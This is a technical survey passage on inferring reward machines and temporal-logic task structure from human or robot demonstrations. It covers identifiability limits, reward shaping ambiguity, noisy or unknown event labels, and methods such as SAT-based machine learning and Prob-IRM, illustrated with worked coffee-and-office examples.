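A single α governs both breaking the rules of a task and following them inefficiently, two kinds of mistake that people might prefer to separate. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) separate them in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. They assume that the demonstrator always satisfies an unknown temporal-logic formula and tries to minimise a cost, such as distance, but may not reach the minimum. The learner infers the formula's structure, the regions of space that its symbols refer to, and unknown parts of the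 cost.

The assumption about cost replaces examples of failure, which can be unsafe to collect from a robot. If a robot arm bends around an empty region although a straight movement would have a lower cost, some constraint must forbid the region. Chou and colleagues express this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations and inequalities that every locally optimal trajectory has to meet. One condition requires the constraints to balance the slope of the cost at every step, and another lets a constraint contribute to that balance only where the trajectory touches the constraint's boundary. When demonstrations are imperfect, there may be no formula that meets the conditions exactly. The learner then minimises the total violation of these two conditions, but still requires every demonstration to satisfy the formula.

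How much the learner can infer depends on how good the demonstrator's plan is. To locate the regions, the learner needs only a plan that satisfies the formula and is carried out with locally efficient movements. Inferring the logical structure requires stronger assumptions about the plan. At the fork, a coffee run satisfies both "reach the office" and "coffee, then office", so both formulas remain possible if the learner assumes only that the plan is valid. If it can also assume that the demonstrator chose the shortest valid plan, the learner can rule out "reach the office", because a shorter route was available.

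Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations if one exists. They tested it on tasks for a seven-joint robot arm and a quadrotor, and report that it outperformed earlier methods that also learn only from successful examples. The method has no posterior, and a single direct run rules out "coffee, then office". It suits demonstrators who are clumsy but never break a rule. For someone who occasionally forgets the coffee, a likelihood with separate probabilities for forgetting and for taking a detour would fit better, though the learner would then have to estimate two noise levels from the same demonstrations.

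## 2025–2026: What even unlimited demonstrations leave undecided

Suppose the learner knows exactly how the expert makes mistakes, and has watched for so long that it also knows the probability of every action after every history. Some machines may still be impossible to tell apart. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their modelled experts choose every action with the same probability, in every state and after every label history that can occur there. For two such machines M₁ and M₂, each demonstrated action contributes the same factor to both likelihoods, so

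P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = P(M₁)/P(M₂) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, λᵢ, M₁) / P(aᵢ | sᵢ, λᵢ, M₂) = P(M₁)/P(M₂).

If the set of candidate machines is finite and includes the true one, and the expert tries every action occasionally, then as demonstrations accumulate the posterior approaches the prior restricted to machines that are policy-equivalent to the true one. How wide the posterior stays depends on how many such machines there are.

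### Finding machine states from differences in behaviour

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) start from a table of the expert's action probabilities for each environment state s and label history λ. The expert acts on the machine state, so

π(a | s, λ) = π_product(a | s, δ*(u₀, λ)).

The history affects the right-hand side only through the machine state it leads to. If the expert behaves differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. The reverse doesn't hold, because an expert can behave identically in two different machine states.

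In the corridor from the first section, an expert with the task "coffee, then office" follows the exp(αQ) model with α = 5. In the hall, this expert steps left with probability 0.68 before fetching the coffee, 0.28 while carrying it and 0.50 after delivering it. The machine needs at least three states to account for these three different behaviours in the same place.

The method turns such pairs of histories into a constraint problem:

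1. Guess a number of machine states n, starting from one.
2. For every machine state i, label ℓ and machine state j, introduce a yes-or-no variable for "ℓ moves the machine from i to j".
3. Require exactly one destination for each machine state and label.
4. For every pair of histories with different behaviour in some place, require that they end in different machine states.
5. Give the problem to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values meeting all the constraints. If none exist, add a state and try again.
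6. Use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards for the resulting machine.

In the corridor with n = 3, the only solutions are the true transition table and a copy with u₁ and u₂ renamed. Steps 1 to 5 don't use the environment's transition probabilities or assume that the expert is near-optimal. They work for any behaviour that depends on the past through a finite machine.

### How long the histories have to be

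The table of action probabilities is infinite because histories can be arbitrarily long. But Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay prove that histories of up to |S| × u_max² labels are enough, where u_max is an upper bound on the number of machine states.

Suppose a learned machine satisfies the constraints from all histories up to that length but violates one from a longer pair. The true machine then ends in different states after the two long histories, with different behaviour in some environment state s, while the learned machine ends in the same state after both. If the two machines run side by side, each step has an environment state, a state of the true machine and a state of the learned one, which makes at most |S| × u_max² combinations. A longer history must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination.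 Repeating this for both histories produces two short ones with the same conflict, which contradicts the assumption that the learned machine satisfies all constraints from short histories. Shehab and colleagues proved the same bound in 2026 for a learner that must also infer the labelling function.

This argument covers only the transitions, and there are exceptions when rewards may depend only on the machine state and the label. Suppose an expert starts in either a red or a blue room, never returns to it, and can step from either room to the coffee or to the office and then stay there. The expert is rewarded for coffee after a red start and for the office after a blue one. The expert never behaves in two different ways in the same place, so a machine with one state satisfies every constraint. But that machine gives fixed rewards for coffee and for the office, and no fixed rewards make the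 expert prefer coffee from the red room and the office from the blue one. The learner has to add a state or let the reward also depend on the environment state, which the 2025 method allows.

### Four tasks

The patrol task from the first section (visit rooms A, B, C, D in order) has 16 cells and four machine states, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256. In practice, a depth of 6 was enough, and the solver found only six solutions, the true machine's transitions and five renamed copies. The true machine satisfies the constraints at every depth, so once all remaining solutions are equivalent, longer histories can't change the answer. A learner can therefore list the solutions at a small depth and stop if they are all equivalent, provided the assumed maximum size is large enough.

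| Task | Environment states | Maximum machine states | Bound on depth | Depth used | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | The true one |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | The true one |
| Stack blocks in three configurations, in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | The true one |
| Stack blocks, avoiding one configuration | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | One, smaller than the true one |
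| The same | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 |

(The last column treats renamed copies as one machine, except in the final row.)

The hallway task needs longer histories because the expert passes through the hallway between rooms, which increases the shortest history that leads to the last machine state from three labels to five. But even short histories produce many constraints. At depth 6, the patrol task has 168,341 pairs of histories with different behaviour. If the learner knows that staying longer in a room never changes the machine state, it can drop repeated labels, which leaves 7,264 pairs and makes the whole procedure orders of magnitude faster.

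Two further experiments used recorded trajectories instead of exact probabilities, so the solver had to tolerate some wrong constraints. For a simulated robot arm that reached for three coloured targets, a million trajectories left two machines that fitted equally well. The same two remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong constraints, so sampling errors in the constraints didn't cause the ambiguity. For thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations, 200 trajectories of 22 steps gave a single machine with two states, in which a mouse first looks for water, then explores or goes home. This agrees with earlier studies of the same mice, but the researchers allowed only two states, so the result doesn't show that two are enough.

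### When success and failure share a state

In the last stacking task, the robot has to build one configuration of blocks and then another, after which it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it builds a forbidden configuration on the way, it earns 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four states: start, first configuration built, success and dead end. Once the robot reaches success or the dead end, its actions no longer affect its reward, so the modelled expert acts uniformly at random in both states. The smallest machine that fits has three states and merges success with the dead end.

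With four states allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions. Longer histories can't narrow these down to the true four-state machine, because the expert behaves identically after success and after the mistake at every depth. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, however, take the number of solutions as a sign that recovering that machine uniquely requires longer histories. As they describe the task, at least 1,026 four-state transition tables agree with the three-state machine on every possible label sequence. Of these, 432 have an extra state that the machine can never reach, 552 split the merged state in two, and 42 split one of the other states. The true machine accounts for six of the 1,026 tables, one for each way of naming its states.

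The prior therefore determines how many states the learner reports. Among tables in which repeating a label changes nothing, 10,000 have three states and about 2.8 million have four. If the prior gives both sizes equal probability and divides it evenly among the tables of each size, the three-state machine gets at most 36% of the posterior and the true machine at most 0.4%. If the prior favours three states by ten to one, the three-state machine's share can rise to 85%. Even unlimited demonstrations would not change either result. The 2025 method starts from one state and stops at the first size that works, which amounts to an extreme form of this prior.

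Merging the two states does no harm as long as episodes continue forever and the discount factor stays the same. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step from arrival onwards is worth 100, so a machine that gives a single reward of 100 on arrival leads to the same choices in any such environment. But suppose the robot moves to a workshop with a switch that ends the episode. Under the true machine, the robot should avoid the switch after success, because each further step earns 1, but after a mistake the switch makes no difference to its reward. Under the three-state machine with a single reward, the robot is indifferent to the switch in both cases. A supervisor also can't tell from the three-state machine whether the robot completed the task, since the machine ends in the same state either way.

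### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the learner knows the transitions, several sets of rewards can explain the same behaviour. For a machine with one state, policy equivalence reduces to the corresponding notion for ordinary rewards, so reward machines inherit the ambiguities of classical inverse reinforcement learning. The main one is potential shaping, the change to rewards described in the section on mistakes. For a reward machine, assign any number Ψ(u) to each machine state u and replace the rewards by

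ρ′(u, ℓ) = ρ(u, ℓ) + γΨ(δ(u, ℓ)) − Ψ(u).

Every Q-value in machine state u then falls by Ψ(u). All actions lose the same amount, so their probabilities stay the same.

For "coffee, then office" with γ = 0.9, let Ψ be 0.5 while the expert carries coffee and 0 otherwise. The new machine's rewards are 0.45 for fetching the coffee, 0.5 for delivering it, and −0.05 for every other step with coffee in hand. At the start, the value of stepping left is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81, the same as before. An expert with this machine behaves exactly like one who receives a reward of 1 for the delivery and nothing else. A learner who takes the rewards literally would conclude that fetching coffee is nearly half of the goal. Topper and colleagues excluded this alternative by assuming that rewards are either 0 or 1.

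Behaviour also doesn't show how much a reward varies, because the Q-values depend only on its average. Corazza and colleagues allow a machine to give random rewards, and prove that two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy. An expert who receives exactly 1 for a delivery behaves like one who receives 2 half the time and nothing otherwise.

Demonstrations may not even show which outcome the expert wants, because rewards for different outcomes can have the same average. In the earlier example, the lift works one time in five and gives a reward of 1 when it does, so it is worth 0.2 on average, against 0.5 for the stairs. A machine that instead gives a reward of 0.25 when the lift gets stuck has the same average, since 0.8 × 0.25 is also 0.2. An expert with either machine takes the lift with probability 0.18 at α = 5, so no number of trips in this building can show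 whether the expert wants to reach the top floor or get stuck.

### Demonstrations in a second environment

A second building can settle this if its lift works nine times in ten. The lift is worth 0.9 to the expert who wants to reach the top and 0.025 to the one who wants to get stuck. At α = 5, they take it with probabilities 0.88 and 0.09, so one lift ride there favours the first machine by about ten to one. To combine the evidence from both buildings, the learner multiplies the likelihoods, assuming that the expert has the same machine in both. Unlimited demonstrations then leave only the machines that are policy-equivalent to the true one in both environments.

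Another environment can also test events that never occur separately in the first. In the search over automata, demonstrations at the two-route fork couldn't distinguish "fetch coffee" from "coffee, then office". With discounting, they still can't if the coffee corner is one step before the office and "fetch coffee" gives a reward of 0.9 there.

In a second environment, the expert is at a coffee corner with two exits, one leading to the office in one step and the other leading home. With coffee already in hand, the "fetch coffee" expert chooses at random, while the "coffee, then office" expert goes to the office with probability 0.993 at α = 5. Ten trips to the office favour "coffee, then office" by more than 900 to 1. A single trip home favours "fetch coffee" by about 75 to 1, so the second environment can also reverse a conclusion that came only from the prior.

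For ordinary rewards, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. Their result doesn't apply directly to reward machines because it concerns rewards that depend on the current state and action. Shaping such a reward adds an average over the possible next states. This average changes with the transition probabilities, so a shaped reward that explains the behaviour in one environment generally fails to do so in another. A reward machine instead gives rewards according to the label that actually occurs. The shaping formula above therefore works for any transition probabilities and any labelling function, and no second environment with the same discount factor can rule it out.

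Changing the discount factor does help. An impatient expert with γ = 0.5 and α = 5 starts the corridor task by stepping left with probability 0.72 if only the delivery is rewarded, and 0.89 under the shaped rewards, because the reward for coffee comes sooner. If every machine state has some label that leaves it unchanged, and transitions connect all the states, two discount factors reduce this form of shaping to a constant added to every reward. Cao and colleagues also proved in 2021 that two discount factors are enough to determine ordinary rewards up to a constant. In practice, it is hard to find an expert whose patience changes by a known amount while the goal stays the same.

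This leftover ambiguity is mostly harmless for planning, since shaped machines lead to the same behaviour wherever episodes continue and the discount factor is unchanged. The lift and coffee-corner examples are more serious because the candidate machines lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. A learner who plans to reuse a machine should therefore measure how much behaviour varies across the remaining candidates in the new environment. If it doesn't vary, a wide posterior over reward values is not a problem there.

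### Testing a pair of candidates

In October 2026, Murjani and Patel published a test for whether data can ever distinguish two given models, along with the theorem on fixed posterior odds mentioned in the first section. Their work concerns history-dependent dynamics and doesn't infer rewards from an expert. A known policy chooses the actions, so its probabilities cancel and the environment's responses distinguish the models, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses the expert's actions as evidence.

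One of their examples shows that visiting every state isn't enough to tell two models apart. In a maze, one model stores a cue and the other has no memory. If the agent waits, both models predict a random observation. If it runs to the end, the observation reveals the cue under the first model but is still random under the second. An agent that always waits reaches each of the first model's two cue-storing states with probability 1/2, but the odds between the models never change. Murjani and Patel checked this example and the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

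Their test runs the two automata side by side and explores every pair of states that the policy can reach. If the predictions agree for every action the policy can take, no amount of data will tell the models apart. Otherwise, the test returns the first pair of states and action where they disagree, which identifies the experiment that would tell the models apart. The running time grows in proportion to the number of state pairs. The test agreed with a brute-force comparison on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried, and took 4.65 seconds on a product automaton with about a million state pairs.

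The same search would decide whether two reward machines are policy-equivalent. The learner would first plan for each machine to obtain its expert's action probabilities, then explore the reachable combinations of an environment state and one state from each machine, which are the combinations the depth bound counts. If the two experts act alike in all of them, the machines are policy-equivalent. Otherwise, the first disagreement gives a shortest history after which demonstrations can distinguish the machines. An exactly optimal expert may never reach that history, but one who sometimes makes mistakes eventually will.

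Finding the missing experiment matters most when it requires a long sequence of particular actions. In a simulated corridor where the two models differ only after eight steps, 25 random trajectories typically favoured the true model by a factor of about 2.5, while running the identified experiment 25 times gave a factor of about 10¹⁵. In the four small simulated environments that Murjani and Patel also tested, the identified experiments did no better than random exploration, because a random agent found the differences within a few steps.

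A short-sighted search for experiments can also fail. In all four environments, the first action on its own provided no information about which model was right, and a method that chose one action at a time succeeded in only two of them. Searching over whole sequences succeeded in all four, but the computation required grows exponentially with sequence length. A learner who chooses where an expert should demonstrate faces a similar problem, because a new environment helps only if the expert reaches a situation where the candidates predict different choices.

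The test also needs both candidates in advance. It could confirm that the three-state and four-state stacking machines are equivalent, but it wouldn't find the other thousand tables. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether data identify a single model within a large class whose members nobody has listed.

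## 2024–2026: Event labels that are noisy or never observed

So far, the learner has read the same event labels as the expert. Real recordings usually contain positions and movements, and something has to turn these into "coffee" or "office". The learner may be in one of three situations:

- A detector reports the events and sometimes errs, at rates the learner knows.
- The expert saw what happened, but the recording leaves it out. If a coffee machine sometimes runs dry, for instance, the expert knows whether the cup is full, while the recording only shows someone standing at the machine.
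- Each place has a permanent label, but the learner doesn't know which place has which label.

The learner handles a faulty detector and a missing label the same way, by updating a belief over machine states at each step. This method fails when the labelling function is unknown, because a wrong guess about a place's label is wrong on every visit.

### What a detector's report is worth

Even an accurate detector provides weak evidence of a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor fires 99% of the time when there is coffee and stays silent 99% of the time when there isn't. After it fires, the probability of coffee is only

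0.99 × 2/108 / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

After it stays silent, the probability is about 0.0002.

This calculation treats each event separately, so the probability of coffee depends only on the coffee sensor. If the office sensor fires in the same cell, the learner gives some probability to "coffee and office together", even if the building has no such cell. *RM-VLM* (2026), which gets its labels from a vision-language model, adds a prior over which events can occur together. It estimates the model's error rates by comparing predicted labels with the true ones on a set of trajectories. A learner with no true labels has to get the error rates another way.

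### A belief over machine states

Suppose the expert knows the true labels and that, given the places visited, the labels and the detector's errors are independent from step to step. Let qₜ(ℓ) be the probability of label ℓ at step t, given the place and the detector's report. If there is no detector, qₜ(ℓ) is how often ℓ occurs in that place.

For a candidate machine M, let fₜ(u) be the joint probability of the expert's actions before step t and of the machine being in state u at step t. The learner starts with f₀(u₀) = 1 and zero for every other state, then computes

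fₜ₊₁(u′) = Σ_u fₜ(u) · π_M(aₜ | sₜ, u) · Σ_{ℓ: δ(u, ℓ) = u′} qₜ₊₁(ℓ).

Here π_M is the policy of an expert with machine M, for example the exp(αQ) model in the product process. The inner sum covers every label that would move the machine from u to u′, so the result no longer contains the labels. After the last step, the likelihood P(D | M) is proportional to Σ_u f(u). The omitted factors are the same for every candidate machine, as long as the environment and the detector don't depend on the expert's objective.

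This is the standard forward algorithm for a hidden Markov model, a process whose state changes at random and can be observed only through its effects. Here the hidden state is the machine state, and the observed effects are the expert's actions.

In the corridor from the first section, suppose an expert with the task "coffee, then office" walks left to the coffee room, back to the hall and on to the office. The expert follows the exp(αQ) model with α = 5 and plans as if the coffee machine always works. Based on a detector's output, the probability that the cup was filled is 65%. The learner's belief changes as follows.

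| After | No coffee (u₀) | Carrying coffee (u₁) |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's report | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The expert leaves the coffee room | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| The expert heads right from the hall | 0.13 | 0.87 |

An expert with an empty cup would probably have stayed to try again or turned back in the hall, so the two later actions are evidence about the earlier label. The demonstration has a likelihood of 0.30 if the cup was full and 0.09 if it was empty. The recursion gives their weighted average, 0.23.

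With four possible labels per step, a 25-step demonstration has about 10¹⁵ possible label sequences. For a machine with three states, the recursion needs only 3 × 4 × 25 = 300 terms.

An agent that performs a task itself needs a simpler version. Its actions depend on its belief, so they provide no new information about the labels, and the factor π_M drops out. *RM-VLM* updates such a belief online, because tracking a single machine state from noisy labels can make the agent perform much worse.

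The expert may also have to rely on a faulty detector. If so, the expert doesn't know u either, and π_M(a | s, u) is the wrong model. The learner then has to model what the expert believed at each step, which requires planning over beliefs instead of machine states.

### Noisy labels with task feedback

Most research on noisy labels concerns reinforcement learning, where the agent receives feedback about the task. Parac and colleagues (2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine from noisy labels while training an agent to use it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends the method to continuous environments and neural network policies.

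Prob-IRM samples several ordinary recordings from each noisy one, including each event at each step with its estimated probability. A logic-programming system then looks for the machine that minimises the sum of its length and the penalties for the samples it fails to explain. This score resembles the energy in the 2021 search over automata, which added description length and surprise. Prob-IRM selects a single machine and does not estimate how probable the others are. The agent collects episodes using the current machine, and Prob-IRM learns a new machine whenever an episode seems to contradict the current one.

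The learner observes without error whether each episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal. The reward is also fixed in advance at 1 for success, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise, so the learner only has to find the structure.

These signals help resolve uncertain labels. If the coffee label has a probability of 0.65 in a successful episode, about 35 in 100 sampled versions show only a visit to the office, followed by success. Those versions fit "reach the office" but not "coffee, then office". The learner can reject "reach the office" once the agent visits the office without coffee and the episode continues. In the corridor demonstration, the learner's belief that the cup was full reached only 0.87. Under "coffee, then office", a success signal at the office would have raised it to 1, and an episode that continued would have lowered it to 0.

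Once the agent in the 2026 version of Prob-IRM performs well, its recordings, like expert demonstrations, concentrate on near-optimal paths and contain few failures. Prob-IRM therefore generates additional examples from the current machine, including paths that end in failure. These examples preserve information from earlier episodes, but someone who has only expert demonstrations has no earlier failures to preserve.

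Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine similar techniques in PI-GLS (Probabilistic Induction with Genetic Local Search). It infers the uncertain labels with Bayes' rule, samples symbolic recordings from them, and improves candidate reward machines with a genetic search that makes local changes. PI-GLS is also a reinforcement learning method, so its agent learns from rewards, which demonstrations don't contain.

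Both groups report that their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines, in Zhu and colleagues' case even under severe noise. But Parac and colleagues acknowledge that the learned machines may be imperfect. An agent can perform well with a wrong machine, as in Topper and colleagues' recharging task.

### One unknown label, many demonstrations

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that has to dig up gold and then go to a depot. It can't reliably tell gold from fool's gold, and it assigns one square a 0.6 probability of containing gold. If the robot digs there twice and treats the two attempts as independent, it concludes that it has gold with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. But both attempts have the same outcome, so the correct probability is still 0.6.

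Treating visits as independent can also waste evidence. Suppose the coffee sensor from the office example fires on two separate visits to the same cell, and its errors are independent. The two reports together raise the probability of a coffee machine there to 0.995. A learner that evaluates each visit separately assigns a probability of 0.65 both times, which gives only a 0.88 probability that the expert got coffee at least once.

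If the labelling function L is fixed but unknown, the learner therefore has to compute the likelihood of all demonstrations under one labelling before averaging over labellings:

P(D | M) = Σ_L P(L) · ∏_d P(D_d | M, L),

where D_d is the d-th demonstration. Reversing the order of the sum and the product would let a place change its label between demonstrations.

At the two-route fork, machine A is "reach the office" and machine B is "coffee, then office", with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 5 and a known coffee corner, three trips by the long route raised the probability of B to about 0.90. Now suppose the learner doesn't know what is at the corner, and considers coffee and nothing equally likely. If there is coffee, an expert with machine B takes the long route three times with probability 0.926. If there is nothing, machine B makes both routes worthless, and the probability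 is 0.5³ = 0.125. The average is 0.526. Machine A doesn't depend on the corner and still gives 0.027, so the probability of B is

0.2 × 0.526 / (0.2 × 0.526 + 0.8 × 0.027) ≈ 0.83.

The trips also raise the probability that the corner has coffee from 0.50 to 0.82. Other assumptions about the corner lead to different results.

| What is at the corner | Probability of B after three long trips |
|---|---|
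| Coffee, and the learner knows it | 0.90 |
| Nothing, and the learner knows it | 0.54 |
| Always coffee or always nothing, and only the expert knows which | 0.83 |
| Coffee on a random half of trips, and the expert knows before choosing | 0.79 |
| Coffee on a random half of trips, and the expert finds out on arrival | 0.86 |

Even with nothing at the corner, the trips favour B. This is because an expert who can't earn any reward takes the long route half the time, which is more often than an expert who just wants to reach the office.

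Confusing a fixed label with a changing one can reverse a conclusion, even though 0.83 and 0.79 are close. Suppose the corner is always empty, and an expert with machine B splits 30 trips evenly between the routes. A learner who averages over the two labellings once gives B a probability of 0.64. A learner who averages separately for each trip expects an expert with machine B to take the long route on 74% of trips, so gives B a probability of only 0.07.

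Some labels remain uncertain however many demonstrations the learner sees. Suppose the corner has either coffee or mail, with equal probability, and there is a third machine C, "mail, then office". Machines B and C each have a prior probability of 0.1. Swapping the words "coffee" and "mail" turns machine B with a coffee corner into machine C with a mail corner, without changing the expert's behaviour or the prior. Every possible demonstration therefore has the same total likelihood under B and C. After three long trips, A has a probability of 0.17, and B and C have 0.42 each. More trips can rule out A, but B and C will always remain equally probable. Their odds are fixed in the same way as in Murjani and Patel's theorem.

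The tie doesn't matter while the agent stays in this building. After three trips, the learner can be 73% sure that the corner has what the expert needs, so it can go there first. In another building with separate coffee and mail rooms, it can't tell which to visit. Telling the learner once that the corner has coffee raises B to 0.73 and lowers C to 0.10. A prior that favours coffee over mail by four to one also helps, but then the odds of B against C can never exceed four to one.

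### Inferring the labels and the machine together

In April 2026, Shehab and colleagues extended their constraint method to learners that see the sequence of cells the expert visited but not the labels, rewards or machine states. The learner also knows the environment's transition probabilities, an upper bound on the number of machine states, and the exact probability of each expert action after every history of cells up to some length. The expert follows the maximum causal entropy policy for an unknown machine.

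Differences in behaviour can reveal labels as well as machine states. In the corridor, an expert who has returned to the hall goes right with probability 0.72 after visiting the coffee room and 0.32 after visiting the office. The two histories must therefore lead to different machine states, but they differ only in the room visited. If both rooms had the same label, both histories would produce the same label sequence and end in the same machine state, so the rooms must have different labels.

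Shehab and colleagues encode this for a satisfiability solver by adding a yes-or-no variable for each statement "cell k has label p" to the variables for the machine's transitions. They require every cell to have exactly one label and keep the other constraints the same as with known labels.

The bound on history length from the previous section still holds. The true and learned machines now use different labellings, but both read the same cell, so running them side by side doesn't create more combinations.

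The solver can't recover the names of the labels. In the patrol task, the names of the four machine states can be assigned in six ways with the initial state fixed, and the names of the four labels in six ways with the first cell's label fixed, so any solution has up to 36 versions that differ only in names. To use the machine elsewhere, a learner still has to find out which group of cells is "coffee", for the same reason that machines B and C stayed tied.

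Using histories of up to 9 cells, the solver returned exactly those 36 solutions, all equivalent to the true machine and labelling. Without any constraints, there are 4³¹ (about 5 × 10¹⁸) combinations of transitions and labellings, so the behaviour was very informative. Histories of length 6 were enough when the labels were known, but without labels, 1,152 solutions remained at that length, or at least 32 after removing renamed copies. In a second task, a robot had to carry items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. At length 9, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one.

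### Choosing which histories to compare

The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. At length 9, the patrol task has 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs of histories with different behaviour, which take up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final cell, and it still took almost two hours.

They therefore designed an active version that chooses which histories to examine:

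1. Find the solutions that fit all short histories, and draw a sample of them.
2. Look for pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell.
3. Prefer pairs for which about half of the sampled solutions predict the same machine state and the other half predict different ones.
4. Obtain the expert's action probabilities after the best 250 pairs, and add a constraint wherever the behaviour differs.
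5. Solve again, and continue with longer histories until all remaining solutions are renamings of each other.

A pair that divides the candidates evenly can eliminate half of them if the expert's behaviour differs. Shah and colleagues used the same idea in 2020, when their robot asked about performances with a 50% chance of being acceptable. The 2026 method counts all solutions equally, whereas a Bayesian learner would weight them by their posterior probabilities.

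| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for those pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Mean total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

With a sample of 200 solutions, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the 36 correct solutions by length 13. Choosing pairs at random left 378 solutions on average. In the pickup task, the active method succeeded in all 15 trials by length 12 with a sample of 100 solutions. Choosing pairs at random had produced no useful constraint by length 20.

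### From exact probabilities to recorded behaviour

These results show what can be learned from behaviour in principle, since Shehab and colleagues assume exact action probabilities and leave robustness to finite data for later work. The active version also needs these probabilities for the specific histories it selects, which a fixed set of recordings may not contain.

When probabilities are estimated, almost any two histories appear to differ. Murjani and Patel face the same problem when comparing estimated models, and ignore differences within a tolerance. Their method works if every estimation error is less than a quarter of the smallest real difference. In the corridor, the probabilities of stepping left from the hall are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.28, so the smallest real difference is about 0.18 and the errors have to stay below 0.046. Estimating one probability that accurately, with 95% confidence,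 takes about 460 recorded choices after the same history. A similar standard for all 382,000 histories in the patrol task would require about 175 million recorded choices.

A likelihood uses data more efficiently because it doesn't estimate each history separately. Under a given machine and labelling, all histories that lead to the same machine state share the same action probabilities, so the likelihood compares the actions on every visit to the hall with coffee in hand against the same probabilities. But four labels on 16 cells allow about 4.3 billion labellings, and each requires a new plan because it changes the product process. None of the methods in this section computes a posterior over machines and labellings from demonstrations. A sampler could change one cell's label or one transition at a time, but it would face the same planning burden as Topper and colleagues' search.

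Unknown labels also create a new kind of ambiguity, because a machine can use the layout of a building in place of a label. Suppose that, in the corridor, the hall and the office share the label "other". The following machine has one more state and one fewer label than the true machine.

| Machine state | "coffee" | "other" |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ (no coffee yet) | v₁, 0 | v₀, 0 |
| v₁ (in the coffee room) | v₁, 0 | v₂, 0 |
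| v₂ (one step away) | v₁, 0 | v₃, 1 |
| v₃ (finished) | v₃, 0 | v₃, 0 |

It rewards the expert for being two steps away from the coffee room after fetching coffee. In this corridor, that always means arriving in the office, so the expert behaves exactly as it would under "coffee, then office". If the hall were one cell longer, the expert would get the reward before reaching the office.

Shehab and colleagues define a minimal solution as one with the fewest machine states, which rules out this machine. A prior that counts table entries would slightly favour it, because it has eight entries and the true machine has nine. When the labels are unknown, the prior has to weigh extra labels against extra states. If it weighs them badly, demonstrations in a single building may never correct the error.

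### Learning labels from rewards or images

Other methods learn the labels with the help of information that state histories lack. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a neural network to assign label probabilities to positions or images, and learn the machine's transitions at the same time. Their update,

q′ = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) · q T_ℓ,

is the forward recursion without the expert's actions. Here q is the belief over machine states, p(ℓ) is the probability the network gives to label ℓ, and T_ℓ is a matrix of transition probabilities for that label. Because the transitions are probabilities rather than fixed table entries, gradient methods can adjust them. A temperature setting pushes them towards 0 or 1.

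The method trains on the reward the agent observed at every step, using errors in its reward predictions to adjust both the labels and the transitions. Agents with this memory generally earned more than agents with recurrent neural networks, especially on tasks with items to avoid, where every violation led to an immediate penalty. The researchers gave the method the correct number of labels, five. Allowing 5 or 30 machine states made little difference to the rewards, so the agent's performance gives little indication of how many states the task needs.

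In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Malomgré and colleagues (2024) start from demonstrations, as an inverse reinforcement learning method must, but they derive the events from visual demonstrations of robot tasks instead of relying on a list of labels. Images can provide evidence about labels that cell numbers can't, since two places that look alike probably have the same label. They can also help the learner choose between equally probable names if it knows what the named things look like. If an image of the corner is four times as probable for a coffee corner as for a mail room, the odds of "coffee, then office" against "mail, then office" can rise to four to one, but further trips past the same corner can't raise them further.
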